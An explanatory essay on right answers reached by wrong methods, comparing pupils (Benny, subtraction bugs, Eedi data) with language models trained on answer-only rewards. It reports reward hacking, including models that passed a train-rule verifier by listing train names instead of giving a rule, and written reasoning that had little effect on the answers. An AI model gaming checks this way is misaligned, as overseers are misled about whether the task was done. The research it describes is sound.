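# Answer-only rewards and right answers reached by wrong methods: evidence from pupils and AI training

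## Right answers, wrong methods and how answer-only rewards work

A learner can reach a right answer by a wrong method. Take the subtraction (-8) - (-5). A pupil who reasons that 8 minus 5 is 3, and that the negatives must make the result negative, writes -3, which is correct. The same reasoning gives -3 for (-5) - (-8), where the correct answer is 3. This example comes from *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026), which reports flawed reasoning behind correct answers in 343 of 20,964 pupil responses. A teacher who marks only answers would mark the first subtraction correct and miss the flawed reasoning. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do much of their training in a similar way, using an answer-only reward (also called an outcome reward), which depends only on whether the final output passes a check. For both pupils and models, the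 question is when such rewards let flawed methods persist and when they eliminate them.

The pupil's rule gives the wrong answer to (-a) - (-b), with a and b positive, whenever a is smaller than b. The correct answer is b - a, but the rule always gives minus the gap between a and b, which is correct only when a is at least as large as b. So a pupil who does not understand signed subtraction would get full marks on a worksheet of these problems if a were always larger than b.

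If a known wrong procedure gives the right answer to a problem, that problem is a non-discriminating item for the procedure. Imran and Bulathwela cite the mathematics teacher Craig Barton's principle that nobody should be able to answer a diagnostic question correctly while still holding the misconception it tests for. Under this principle, non-discriminating items do not belong in diagnostic tests. The reversed problem, (-5) - (-8), can serve as a transfer test, which is a changed problem on which a sound method still works but the suspected flawed one fails.

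One failure on a transfer test is weak evidence of a wrong method, since people also make careless mistakes. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980), a study of children's subtraction errors, distinguishes bugs from slips. A bug is a wrong procedure that the learner applies consistently, while a slip is an unintended mistake. Attributing a bug to a pupil means predicting both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn required a bug to account for a whole test before they would say it existed. They also quote a conjecture that a child who always borrows, needed or not, may have seen a run of examples in which borrowing was always necessary. Those examples are non-discriminating items for "always borrow", because the wrong rule gives the right answer on each of them.

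At most four well-chosen problems are needed to identify any rule for adding signed numbers that a pupil applies consistently. *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests* (Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues, 1980) describes each rule by what the pupil does with the sizes of the numbers and how the pupil picks the sign. A pupil who answers 11 to -5 + 6 has added the sizes, but three rules could explain the plus sign: take the sign of the number larger in size, take the sign of the second number, or always write a plus. If the same pupil then answers 16 to 7 + -9, only "always write a plus" fits, because -9 is both larger in size and second, so the other two rules would give -16. Another rule in the paper is to subtract the sizes and always write a minus. This is the rule from the opening example, though the paper reports it for addition problems. One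 pupil's answers fitted it in three of the four parallel parts of a test.

### Training on checked answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two attempts at the same question usually differ. Training changes the probabilities.

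Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on attempts scored by an automatic check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models. Earlier practice had used a reward model, a second network trained to predict which outputs people prefer, and the recipe put a verification function in its place. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular. One round of training goes like this:

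1. The model makes several attempts at one problem. Each complete attempt, reasoning and answer together, is a rollout. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question and 32 questions per training step.
2. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, decides whether each rollout earns the reward. In mathematics it typically takes the final answer from a marked place, such as a box, and compares it with the answer key. For code it runs the program on test cases. In the simplest version a pass earns 1 and a failure 0.
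3. The training algorithm compares each rollout with the rest of its group. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, it subtracts the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Further terms in the formula limit how far the model can move.

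In symbols, for rewards r₁ to r_G in a group of G rollouts:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Nothing in this formula refers to the reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers wanted it so: they based the reward on final answers "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself", in the hope that the model would find methods its makers had not thought of. (They did add a format reward, weighted equally with the reward for accuracy, for putting the reasoning between special tags. It checked that the tags were there, whatever stood between them.)

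Suppose a model makes four attempts at (-8) - (-5).

| Attempt | Written method | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Subtracting -5 means adding 5, so -8 + 5 | -3 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 8 minus 5 is 3; there are negatives, so attach a minus | -3 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 8 plus 5 is 13; attach a minus | -13 | 0 | -1 |
| D | 8 minus 5 is 3; ignore the signs | 3 | 0 | -1 |

The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every advantage is plus or minus 1, and attempts A and B get the same credit. In the answer-only version of GRPO, every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so the sentence in B that uses the invalid rule gets the same advantage as the sentence in A that correctly explains the subtraction.

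Attempt B is a flawed positive, which *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines as a rollout whose final answer matches the key but whose reasoning contains at least one logically invalid step. *FAPO* uses rewards of 1 and -1 instead of 1 and 0, which gives the same advantages. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages here plus and minus 0.5. With either change, A and B still get the same advantage as each other.

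The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage, which sets how much credit a completion gets, expresses only how that completion compares with others on the same prompt. If B were the one success among four attempts, its advantage would rise from 1 to about 1.73, so a lucky wrong method can receive more credit on a hard problem than on an easy one. If all four attempts reached -3, two soundly and two by B's rule, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. So if a flawed method always gives the right answer to a problem, training on that problem neither encourages nor discourages the method once the model has stopped making other mistakes on it.

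On a second problem, (-5) - (-8), method A gives 3 and earns the reward. B gives -3 and loses it, as it should on a transfer test. But D, which ignores the signs, also gives 3, and its advantage changes from -1 to +1. A problem that exposes one wrong rule can therefore reward another. Only A succeeds on both problems. Over a whole training set, whether B's rule is reinforced depends on how often it succeeds compared with the other methods, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that this comparison generally favors correct reasoning.

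The obvious remedy is a process reward, which depends on the quality of the reasoning steps as well as, or instead of, the answer. *DeepSeekMath* tried one that scored each step separately, so A and B could receive different scores. DeepSeek nonetheless used no neural reward models, for either answers or steps, in the reasoning part of its later training. Its researchers chose a check that ignores the reasoning because they trusted it more. They had observed that models in large-scale training learn to exploit the faults of neural scorers, a failure known as reward hacking, and retraining the scorers takes a lot of computing.

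Answer checkers also make mistakes. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts as right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and AI judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. Attempt B is different because its answer, -3, is correct, so the verifier was right to accept it. Gupta and Joshi point out that what counts as a false positive depends on what the designer meant to reward, so B would be one too if the aim was valid reasoning. Limiting the term to wrong answers is more helpful here because the remedies differ: a perfect answer checker would remove every false positive but no flawed positives.

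### What "wrong reasons" can mean in a model

When people say a pupil was "right for the wrong reasons", they nearly always mean that the working contains an invalid step, as in attempt B. A person or a second model can check for such a step in a model's work by reading the rollout, but the reliability of the finding depends on how well that reader can spot errors.

Written reasoning can also be valid without affecting the answer, much as a pupil might copy an answer from a neighbour and then fill in plausible working. Reading the reasoning will not reveal this, so Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They stopped the reasoning after each token in turn, made the model answer at once, and measured how far the probability of its answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. The average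 difference is their score for causal importance, and a score near zero means that the model's answer was in effect fixed before it began to write. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, by answer-only RLVR on 40 puzzle tasks. The score fell on 19 of the 40, and ended below 0.1 on 18. On tasks where the written reasoning ended up mattering little, training the model to answer directly improved accuracy about as much as training it with reasoning.

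A model with a low score of this kind may still have used a sound method, computing the answer properly in its internal layers without writing those steps down. But the score does make the written steps less reliable as evidence of the method, whether they are valid or invalid. An invalid step that the answer never depended on is therefore weaker evidence of a bug than it appears.

Outputs can also pass the check without doing the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. The list passed because the checker tested only whether each train got the right label. This is a false positive because a list of names isn't a general rule, even though it may contain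 no invalid step.

To detect outputs that listed trains by name instead of giving a rule, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains, kept their colours and other attributes the same, and checked each output again. Renaming breaks a list of the old names but doesn't affect a real rule. This is a transfer test on a finished output, whereas a pupil's transfer test requires a fresh attempt. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, produced none of these shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some of GPT-5's outputs embedded the list in the syntax of a rule, so a quick reader could have mistaken it for a real one.

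### What would count as entrenchment

Reward might entrench a flawed method in three ways. The method may persist, become more common, or resist later correction. Evidence for one of these effects is often not evidence for another.

Persistence is the easiest to observe, since it takes only repeated measurement. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and used a larger model to look for flawed positives during training. Accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share stayed at around 30%. If that is a share of the correct rollouts, as in their survey of models before training, flawed positives became more common among all attempts as accuracy rose. If accuracy doubled from 40% to 80%, for example, they would go from 12% of all attempts to 24%. The result also doesn't establish why the flawed methods persisted, because they might have lasted just as well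 under some other reward.

To show that reward makes a method spread, researchers need to see the method become more common in one run but not in a comparison run. Helff and colleagues did this by training two identical models, changing only the verifier. With the verifier that lists of trains could pass, a gap opened midway through training between the reward the model earned and the reward it would have earned with the trains renamed, and the gap kept widening. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

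Testing whether a wrong method resists correction requires a second phase, in which someone tries to correct it. Tatsuoka and colleagues did this with seventh-graders, using a computer that tested each pupil on signed addition, named the wrong rule it had diagnosed, gave a short review lesson and tested again, for up to three rounds. One pupil kept the same wrong rule after the first review but had the right one after the second. Another attached a minus sign to everything in all three rounds. Both pupils resisted correction, but the study can't connect this to reward because nobody knows how often they had previously been marked right when using their wrong rules. To test for a connection, an experimenter would have to give the same correction to learners who hold the same wrong rule equally firmly, only some of whom have been marked right for using it.

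## An interview study of a pupil who passed tests with wrong rules

The best-known study of a pupil who passed tests with wrong rules is Stanley Erlwanger's *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (1973). Erlwanger, then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, was visiting a sixth-grade class to help pupils who had fallen behind and find out why. Benny, aged twelve, was moving through the course faster than most of the class, and his teacher regarded him as one of her best pupils in mathematics. But he was willing to talk to Erlwanger, and soon told him that 2/10 as a decimal is 1.2 and that 2/1 + 1/2 equals 1.

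Since second grade, Benny had used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a course developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the mid-1960s (Fletcher, 1992, *Individualized Systems of Instruction*). IPI divided mathematics into small units, each with a list of skills to learn. Pupils took a pretest to find out which skills they lacked, worked alone through worksheets on those skills, and had to pass a post-test before moving on. The pass mark was 80 to 85 percent, depending on the test. Pupils who fell short did more exercises on the items they had missed and retook the test, according to Leatham and Winiecke (2014) in *The case of the Case of Benny*, a study of how later researchers have used Erlwanger's paper.

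A teacher's aide checked Benny's answers against a key as quickly as possible and gave the work straight back to him. His teacher would learn of a wrong rule only if he brought it to her, and he spoke to her only to ask for a test, a new assignment or help. The pass mark was in effect an answer-only reward, though it applied to a whole test rather than to each answer. On a test of 20 problems, Benny could miss four and still pass. He could also see which answers the aide had marked wrong and try others.

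### Benny's rules

Benny added or multiplied decimals as if they were whole numbers, then gave the answer as many decimal places as the numbers in the problem had in total. For .7 × .5, he multiplied 7 by 5, counted two decimal places and wrote .35, which is right. For .3 + .4, he added 3 and 4, again counted two places and wrote .07. He used the same rule to get .0088 for .44 + .44 and 2.0 for 4 + 1.6.

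Counting decimal places is the standard method for multiplication, so Benny's products were right and his working was valid. In addition, the same method always gives too small an answer when both numbers are greater than zero and at least one has a decimal place. Unlike the signed-subtraction rule in the opening example, this rule could not have earned Benny a mark on any worksheet of decimal sums. *RYSK* (2011), a blog post in a series on mathematics education research, suggests that his right answers in multiplication reinforced the rule for addition. That's possible, since he explained the two in almost the same words, but Erlwanger didn't test it and doesn't report which rule came first.

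To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and put a point in the result. He turned 5/10 into 1.5 (5 + 10 = 15), 429/100 into 5.29, and 400/400 into 8.00. He got 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, and saw nothing wrong with this when Erlwanger asked about it. When turning decimals into fractions, he said .5 could be 3/2 or 2/3 "or anything as long as it comes out with the answer 5". His rule for turning fractions into decimals is occasionally right, as with 9/6, which does equal 1.5, but far too rarely to pass a test.

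Benny said that fractions have "100 different kinds of rules", and Erlwanger worked out four that Benny used for addition. Two were valid. When the denominators were equal, he added the numerators, and when a fraction had the same numerator and denominator, as in 2/3 + 4/4, he counted it as 1. The other two rules amounted to adding the numerators and adding the denominators, so 2/1 + 1/2 became 3/3, or 1, and 6/10 + 20/100 became 26/110. This can't be right for positive fractions, because the result is never bigger than the larger fraction. But Benny may never have needed this method for a test, because the fraction addition he had completed in IPI was on common denominators, where his rule of adding only the numerators was valid.

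The wrong rules that Erlwanger describes were bugs, but none of them could have earned Benny many marks, so he must have got through the units on decimals some other way. Researchers nevertheless often present him as a pupil whose wrong rules gave right answers. Brodie (2005), in *Using Cognitive and Situative Perspectives to Understand Teacher Interactions with Learner Errors*, writes that Benny's rules "produced many correct answers", but the rules that did so were mainly the valid ones.

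### Fitting answers to the key

When Benny scored below 80 percent, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and quickly changed his own to match it. Erlwanger explains Benny's fast progress this way. The explanation fits the rest of the evidence, but Erlwanger doesn't break down Benny's marks, so nobody can tell how many came from revised answers and how many from valid rules or the layout of the worksheets.

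The worksheets made patterns easy to find. One set began with 6 24/100 = 6.24, followed by similar conversions. A pupil can complete these by writing the whole number, a decimal point and the numerator, without knowing what a hundredth is. This method would fail on 27 5/100, which is 27.05, so a set without such numbers can't distinguish pupils who copy the digits from pupils who understand the conversion. On another set, Erlwanger watched Benny trace over the dotted numerals of a model answer and then work rapidly through the rest. Benny's questions seemed to be about finding the rule or pattern, never about why it worked.

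The key led to false negatives as well as false positives. It listed one answer per problem, so the aide marked a correct answer wrong if Benny had written it in another form. Benny knew that 2/4 and 1/2 are equal, and that he would lose the mark for 2/4 if the key had 1/2. "But all of them are right!" he said. When Erlwanger asked why he didn't tell the staff, he replied that "they have to go by the key".

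Benny was right about 2/4, but the conclusion he drew from it let him keep his wrong rules. He had answered 2 + .8 with 1.0 and 2 + 8/10 with 2 8/10. The correct answer to both is 2 8/10. Benny expected to lose both marks if he swapped his answers, but thought that "really they're the same, no matter what the key says". So he took 1.0 and 2 8/10 to be two forms of one number, like 1/2 and 2/4. In Leatham and Winiecke's reading too, when the aide marked an answer wrong, Benny thought it was correct but in the wrong form.

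On this reading, being marked wrong gave Benny a reason to change his answer but not his rule. That would explain how his rule for adding decimals could survive even though it failed every time. Marking his correct answers wrong would also have done further harm, by giving him good reason to discount the fair marks. Checking his working more strictly would not have been enough, because he also needed a marker who accepted correct answers such as 2/4.

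Benny agreed that he was chasing the answers his teacher wanted, and called it "a wild goose chase". Erlwanger had led him towards this by suggesting that finding answers seemed like a game, so the phrase is weaker evidence than the complaint about 1/2 and 2/4, for which Benny supplied his own example. (Language models that learn what their grader wants may be doing something similar.)

Benny came to think of mathematics as a collection of rules that "a man or someone who was very smart" had invented, perhaps over 50 years. To him, the answers worked like "magic". He said that 2 + .3 was .5 in decimals, 2.3 in pictures and 2 3/10 in fractions. The last two are right and equal, but he saw no need to choose between them and .5. But when Erlwanger pressed him on what happens to a whole number when you add it to a decimal, he said he would really like to know, and planned to go to the library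 that day to find out who made the rules.

### Eight weeks of correction

Erlwanger visited the school twice a week for eight weeks, 45 minutes at a time, for a total of twelve hours at most. He spent part of that time finding out what Benny believed and the rest teaching him decimals, fractions and the reasons behind the rules, using the few physical teaching aids the school had. Benny was eager to learn and eventually "appeared to know what he was doing".

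Five weeks later, Erlwanger interviewed Benny again. Benny correctly converted 29/10 to 2.9 and 8/100 to .08. His old rule would have given 3.9 and 1.08, so these two answers are good evidence that he had stopped using it, at least for tenths and hundredths. When a fraction had a different bottom number, he said it couldn't be converted, because "you can only work with 10". This is false, but before the lessons he had confidently turned any fraction into a decimal.

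For .3 + .4, however, the pupil answered .07 and gave the same reason as before. He answered .7 for 3/10 + 4/10. When Erlwanger showed him the two answers side by side, he accepted both because the second problem had no decimals. He also still thought that 2/1 + 1/2 equaled one whole.

The same lessons seem to have removed one wrong rule and left two others in place. *RYSK* calls this little progress, which is a bit harsh given the conversions. It is hard to say whether the .07 rule came back or had never gone away, since Erlwanger reports no test at the end of the eight weeks. He also doesn't say what work Benny did in class during the five weeks before the last interview, so we can't conclude from the result that answer marking restored the rule.

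Benny's own measurements may have done more to make him doubt it. He had found that he was 157.5 cm tall and a friend was 145.5 cm, and he knew that their combined height was 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30 cm. There was no answer key, so he couldn't attribute the difference to the form of the key's answer, and he began to conjecture about rules and units that might explain it. Erlwanger took this as a sign that Benny was starting to see mathematics as more than applying rules to get correct answers. He recommended more work with physical materials but warned that it wouldn't succeed automatically. Benny had earlier used fraction discs, a standard classroom aid, and had reached a wrong sum with them.

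### What one case can establish

One pupil is enough to refute the claim that anyone who passes IPI's tests must understand the material. The course relied on something close to that claim, since each unit was supposed to build on abilities the pupil had already mastered, and Benny's teacher believed it was true of him. *RYSK* quotes a stronger claim from Steffe and Kieren, who wrote in 1994 that Erlwanger had managed to "falsify (naively)" the behaviorist movement in mathematics education, which defined learning by what pupils could observably do. This goes too far if it means that such courses teach worse than others, because Erlwanger didn't compare courses.

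We also can't tell from this case how common such pupils were. Erlwanger carried out five more case studies in the spring of 1973, but six pupils are still too few to estimate a rate. His dissertation presents the six in pairs, with Benny alongside a pupil called Mat. The journal that had published the first paper printed the longer studies of Benny and Mat in 1975 with a promise to publish the other four, but it never did.

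Leatham and Winiecke found 253 publications that cite the case, in 311 places, and a quarter of those citations were used to support the claim that correct answers do not imply understanding. They consider this influence deserved. On generality, they cite other researchers who argue that the power of the analysis matters more than the number of pupils. This is reasonable if the question is how a pupil could pass without understanding, but analysing one pupil cannot show how many others do. On trustworthiness, they point to the rich detail of the evidence and to researchers' continued use of it. The second is a poor argument, because repeated citation adds no evidence about other pupils. Leatham and Winiecke also report that some citing authors get the details wrong or overgeneralise, and that the 1973 paper has no methods section, although the dissertation discusses methods at length.

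*RYSK* raises the same worry about Khan Academy, a website of lessons and automatically marked exercises. A magazine had praised a fifth-grader who had completed 642 inverse trigonometry problems there, and the post objects that the article gives no evidence that he "is not Benny". The objection is fair as a point about scores, since a count of correct answers can't rule out that a pupil is using wrong rules as Benny did, but it gives no reason to think that this boy was using them.

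The cause is even harder to establish. Erlwanger blamed IPI, because it "rewards correct answers only regardless of how they were obtained", though he allowed that many factors had probably contributed. Benny also learned from fill-in-the-blank worksheets, worked alone, and never discussed mathematics with his classmates, most of whom were on other units. He might have picked up the rule for adding decimals from the worksheets and kept it because nobody talked to him about decimals. To separate these explanations, researchers would need experiments that change only the practice problems or only the marking.

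Brodie's own classroom example helps test Erlwanger's explanation, because the teacher in it did look at the pupils' reasoning. Mr. Peters, who taught a Grade 10 class in South Africa, asked pupils whether x² + 1 can ever be zero when x is a real number. Grace and Rethabile answered correctly that it can't. Their reason was that x² and 1 are unlike terms and cannot be added, which doesn't support the answer, since x² + 1 has a definite value for every x. Mr. Peters read the written answers, chose theirs to open the next lesson and asked the pair to explain it. The class then worked through two better solutions, one by trying values of x and one by arguing that x² is never negative. At the end Grace still wanted to know what the answer was, if it wasn't zero. Brodie asked her to consider overnight whether x² + 1 could equal 10. Grace wrote both that it couldn't, because x² + 1 = x² + 1, and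 that it could, if x = 3.

So pupils can keep giving a right answer for a wrong reason throughout a lesson that focuses on reasons, even when the teacher isn't marking only the answers at the time. Earlier answer-only marking may still have contributed. Brodie attributes the girls' difficulty partly to many years of simplifying expressions, but she doesn't say how their earlier teachers marked that work.

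Leatham and Winiecke mention no reply to Erlwanger from IPI's designers. Fletcher, who reviewed individualised teaching for the US Department of Defense and was sympathetic to it, says IPI evolved over ten years into a successor that added independent inquiry and cooperation between pupils, but he doesn't connect this change with Benny. His evidence for courses of this general kind is about average achievement. He cites a review of 89 studies of programmed instruction in school mathematics, a broader category than IPI, and the review found a gain of 0.11 standard deviations. A small average gain is compatible with everything Erlwanger reported. If the tests in those studies were marked only on answers, a pupil like Benny would have helped to raise the average.

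## How often wrong methods give right answers in pupils' tests

To find out how often pupils reach right answers by wrong methods, researchers need to know how each of many pupils worked, and test scores don't record this. *Rule space Methodology* (Gierl and Leighton, 2025) quotes the psychologists Snow and Lohman, who describe ability, as test theory measures it, as a summary of the "amount correct regardless of how obtained". Two pupils who each get four problems out of six right have the same score, even if one made two careless mistakes and the other used one wrong rule throughout.

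A marker can often tell these two pupils apart by using an error catalogue, a list of the wrong procedures pupils use in a topic. The catalogue describes each procedure precisely enough for a person or a program to work out its answer to any problem, and the marker can compare those answers with a pupil's. A test writer can also use it to check beforehand which problems a wrong procedure would answer correctly.

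### Predicting a pupil's wrong answers

The best-known catalogue of wrong methods covers subtraction. It grew out of a computer model described in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) and then in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978).

The model breaks a skill into a network of steps. Subtracting two numbers uses a step for subtracting one column, which may use a step for borrowing, which in turn uses a step for reducing a digit by one. Each step has a correct program and, on average, two or three faulty ones. To imitate a pupil with a bug, the computer swaps in one of the faulty programs, runs the network and prints the answers. To diagnose a real pupil, it tries each bug, and combinations of bugs, on the problems the pupil has done and keeps those that reproduce the pupil's answers.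 In 1977 a full run for addition and subtraction took about two seconds of computing time.

For much of the school year, one boy's teacher thought his arithmetic errors were random. In one word problem, a family had travelled 2,975 miles and had 1,828 still to go, and he gave the total as 3,191 instead of 4,803. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. So 5 + 8 = 13 became 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 = 17 became 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3. His teacher saw only the answer and assumed he also had trouble with word problems, although he had correctly chosen to add. This bug gives the right answer to any sum that needs no carrying.

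Brown and Burton used their model to diagnose 1,300 pupils from a collection of 20,000 test items. They also used it to generate diagnostic tests and judge how well an existing exam distinguished between bugs. Later researchers ran similar programs on thousands of pupils' tests, examined by hand the errors that no known bug explained, and added any new bugs they found. Brown and VanLehn reported that few new bugs were turning up by 1980. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports 76 observed subtraction bugs and cites other studies that found 68 in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

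### One bug on six problems

A pupil with the bug Always-Borrow-Left borrows from the leftmost column, no matter which column needs it. A pupil with Smaller-From-Larger subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so never borrows. Here is what each bug does on six problems.

| Problem | Correct answer | Always-Borrow-Left | Smaller-From-Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 - 34 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
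| 586 - 243 | 343 | 343 | 343 |
| 63 - 28 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| 427 - 183 | 244 | 244 | 364 |
| 365 - 109 | 256 | 166 | 264 |
| 733 - 216 | 517 | 427 | 523 |

Always-Borrow-Left gets four of the six problems right, including two that need borrowing. In 427 - 183, the tens column has to borrow from the hundreds, which is the leftmost column, so the method works. In 365 - 109, the pupil should reduce the 6 but reduces the 3, and gets 166 instead of 256. Smaller-From-Larger gets only two right, because it fails whenever a problem needs borrowing.

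A pupil with Always-Borrow-Left would get full marks on a test of two-column problems, however long the test was. With the 80 percent pass mark in Benny's course, the pupil would fail a test only if more than one problem in five resembled the last two in the table. The score of four out of six could equally come from two slips. But a careless pupil is unlikely to write both 166 and 427 by chance, so the answers are much better evidence of the bug than the score is.

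VanLehn found this bug in six of 375 pupils who had bugs. Their textbooks introduced borrowing with only two-column problems, where the column to borrow from is both the leftmost one and the next one to the left. He suggests that pupils remember both descriptions and get stuck on the first problem where no column fits both. Some then borrow from the leftmost column, some correctly borrow from the next one to the left, and some don't reduce any digit. If he is right, these pupils' rule was incomplete while they were doing two-column problems, and it became wrong only when a test went beyond what they had learned. Their earlier right answers were then no evidence that they knew where to borrow.

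The explanation also predicts that a pupil may switch between these responses, and VanLehn prints one pupil's test that shows this. The pupil reduced no digit on three problems, borrowed correctly on two and borrowed from the leftmost column on seven. Anyone who saw only the two correct borrowings would have thought the pupil understood borrowing.

Other pupils are more consistent. When VanLehn retested pupils who had kept one bug throughout a test, they often had the same bug two days later, and some had it six months later. In one of his studies, 49% of third-graders had a stable bug and 19% had no bugs. The figures were 27% and 39% for fourth-graders, and 13% and 60% for fifth-graders. The rest, about a third of the third- and fourth-graders and about a quarter of the fifth-graders, fitted neither description. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* reports that diagnostic programs in general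 could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

Even a consistent pupil can be hard to diagnose from answers alone. Brown and colleagues list more than twenty wrong answers that subtraction bugs produce for 15,300 - 9,522, but more than one bug leads to 14,222. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about word problems, and use a language model to write several lines of flawed reasoning for a single wrong answer. In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) wrote 101 documented wrong rules as programs and asked nine language models to predict a simulated pupil's next answer from one mistake. The models did 3 to 15 percentage points better when they saw the steps as well as the answer.

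Catalogues have another limit, which matters more for counting right answers. Researchers find bugs by looking at wrong answers, so they would miss a pupil whose wrong method happened to give the right answer to every problem in the test. We can use a catalogue to work out which problems a bug gets right, but not how many pupils got them right by using it.

### Comparing decimals

Some pupils believe that 0.29 is greater than 0.3 because 29 is greater than 3. Chen and colleagues cite this error from 1989 research by Resnick and others. A simple version of the pupils' rule is "longer is larger", and we can count exactly how often it gives the right answer.

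There are 9 × 90 = 810 ways to pair a one-place decimal from 0.1 to 0.9 with a two-place decimal from 0.01 to 0.99 that doesn't end in zero. A pupil who always chooses the longer decimal as the larger would be right on exactly half of them, 405. This method works when the first decimal digit of the longer number is at least as big as that of the shorter one, as with 0.45 and 0.3, and fails otherwise, as with 0.29 and 0.3.

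A pupil who uses this rule would get full marks on any worksheet made up of pairs like 0.45 and 0.3. On ten pairs drawn at random from the 810, the pupil would have about a 5 percent chance of getting eight or more right.

If a test used only pairs like 0.29 and 0.3, a pupil who believed that shorter decimals are larger would get everything right, so the test also needs pairs in which the longer decimal is larger. To find out whether a pupil is comparing lengths or reading the digits as whole numbers, a teacher could include the pair 0.03 and 0.4. A pupil who thinks longer decimals are larger will wrongly pick 0.03, while one who reads the digits as whole numbers will compare 3 with 4 and correctly pick 0.4.

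### Right answers with flawed explanations

Imran and Bulathwela's data include pupils' explanations of their right answers, which the catalogues lack. The data consist of 20,964 responses to 15 multiple-choice questions on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Pupils chose an answer and wrote a short explanation, and expert raters judged the reasoning. About 60 percent of the responses were right with sound reasoning, and 38 percent were wrong. The other 343, or 1.6 percent, were right with flawed reasoning, which is roughly one in forty of the right answers.

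The rate varied greatly between questions. The signed subtraction (-8) - (-5) produced 138 of the 343 cases, and A/10 = 9/15, where pupils had to find A, produced 107. Together, these two questions account for 71 percent of the cases. The other thirteen produced the remaining 98, including 16 from a question on comparing decimals. The rate on 2y = 24 was only 0.06 percent, which Imran and Bulathwela attribute to the lack of any misunderstanding that gives 12.

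Both of the questions with many cases are procedural, meaning that a pupil could answer them correctly with a memorised rule. The researchers classed six of the 15 questions as procedural, eight as conceptual (such as reading a fraction from a picture) and one as mixed. The odds that a response was right with flawed reasoning were 5.6 times as high on procedural questions as on conceptual ones. Without the two questions, this odds ratio fell to 1.0, meaning no difference. The researchers conclude that the weakness is specific to these two questions, not general to procedural ones.

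The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half is less so. Removing the two worst questions from one group after seeing the results makes that group look better. If vulnerability were unrelated to question type, two vulnerable questions among the fourteen would both be procedural about one time in six. So the data can't rule out that procedural questions are more likely to have this flaw, even though most of these six didn't. Imran and Bulathwela accept that they can't fully separate the question from its type with so few questions, and only one of them classified the questions.

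Their explanation also fits the subtraction better than the fraction. They say that pupils got A = 6 by noticing that 9 - 3 = 6 or by cross-multiplying mechanically. A pupil who always subtracted 3 would get other questions wrong, such as A/5 = 9/15. But cross-multiplying, which here gives 15 × A = 90 and so A = 6, works for every pair of equivalent fractions. A pupil who cross-multiplies without knowing why it works has a gap in understanding rather than a bug, and changing the numbers would not expose it.

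For all these reasons, 1.6 percent is a poor guide to mathematics tests in general. A platform that replaced the two questions would probably get a much lower figure, and one that used many like them would get a higher one. The explanations averaged 16 words, which is often too short to show a method. Some of the 343 pupils may have guessed from the options, and some pupils whose explanations were rated sound may have left out a flawed step. Each judgement also rests on a single response, so none of the 343 pupils has a proven bug by Brown and VanLehn's standard, which requires a bug to explain a whole test.

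### Why false alarms outnumber detections

A program might read pupils' explanations when teachers can't read them all. Imran and Bulathwela found that small language models they had trained on labelled Eedi responses (fine-tuned classifiers) identified about 57 percent of the right answers that pupils had reached by flawed reasoning. The best general-purpose language models identified about 84 percent without such training. These figures are based on 61 test cases, so the 84 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 91 percent.

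The classifiers were almost perfect at recognising wrong answers, which an answer key can do anyway. When they missed a flawed explanation, their output had depended more on the answer than on the explanation. The researchers take this as a sign that the classifiers had learned to treat a correct answer as proof of correct reasoning. (Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, also found fewer reasoning errors in AI-written solutions when the final answer was right.)

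Right answers with flawed reasoning are so rare that even a model that detects most of them raises more false alarms than correct ones. In 1,000 responses like those from Eedi, about 16 are right with flawed reasoning and about 600 are right with sound reasoning. The model Gemma 4 26B, also from Google, finds 84 percent of the 16, or about 13. It also wrongly flags 18 percent of the 600, or 108. A teacher who followed up every flag on a right answer would question about eight pupils with sound reasoning for each one with a misconception.

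In general, with a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f:

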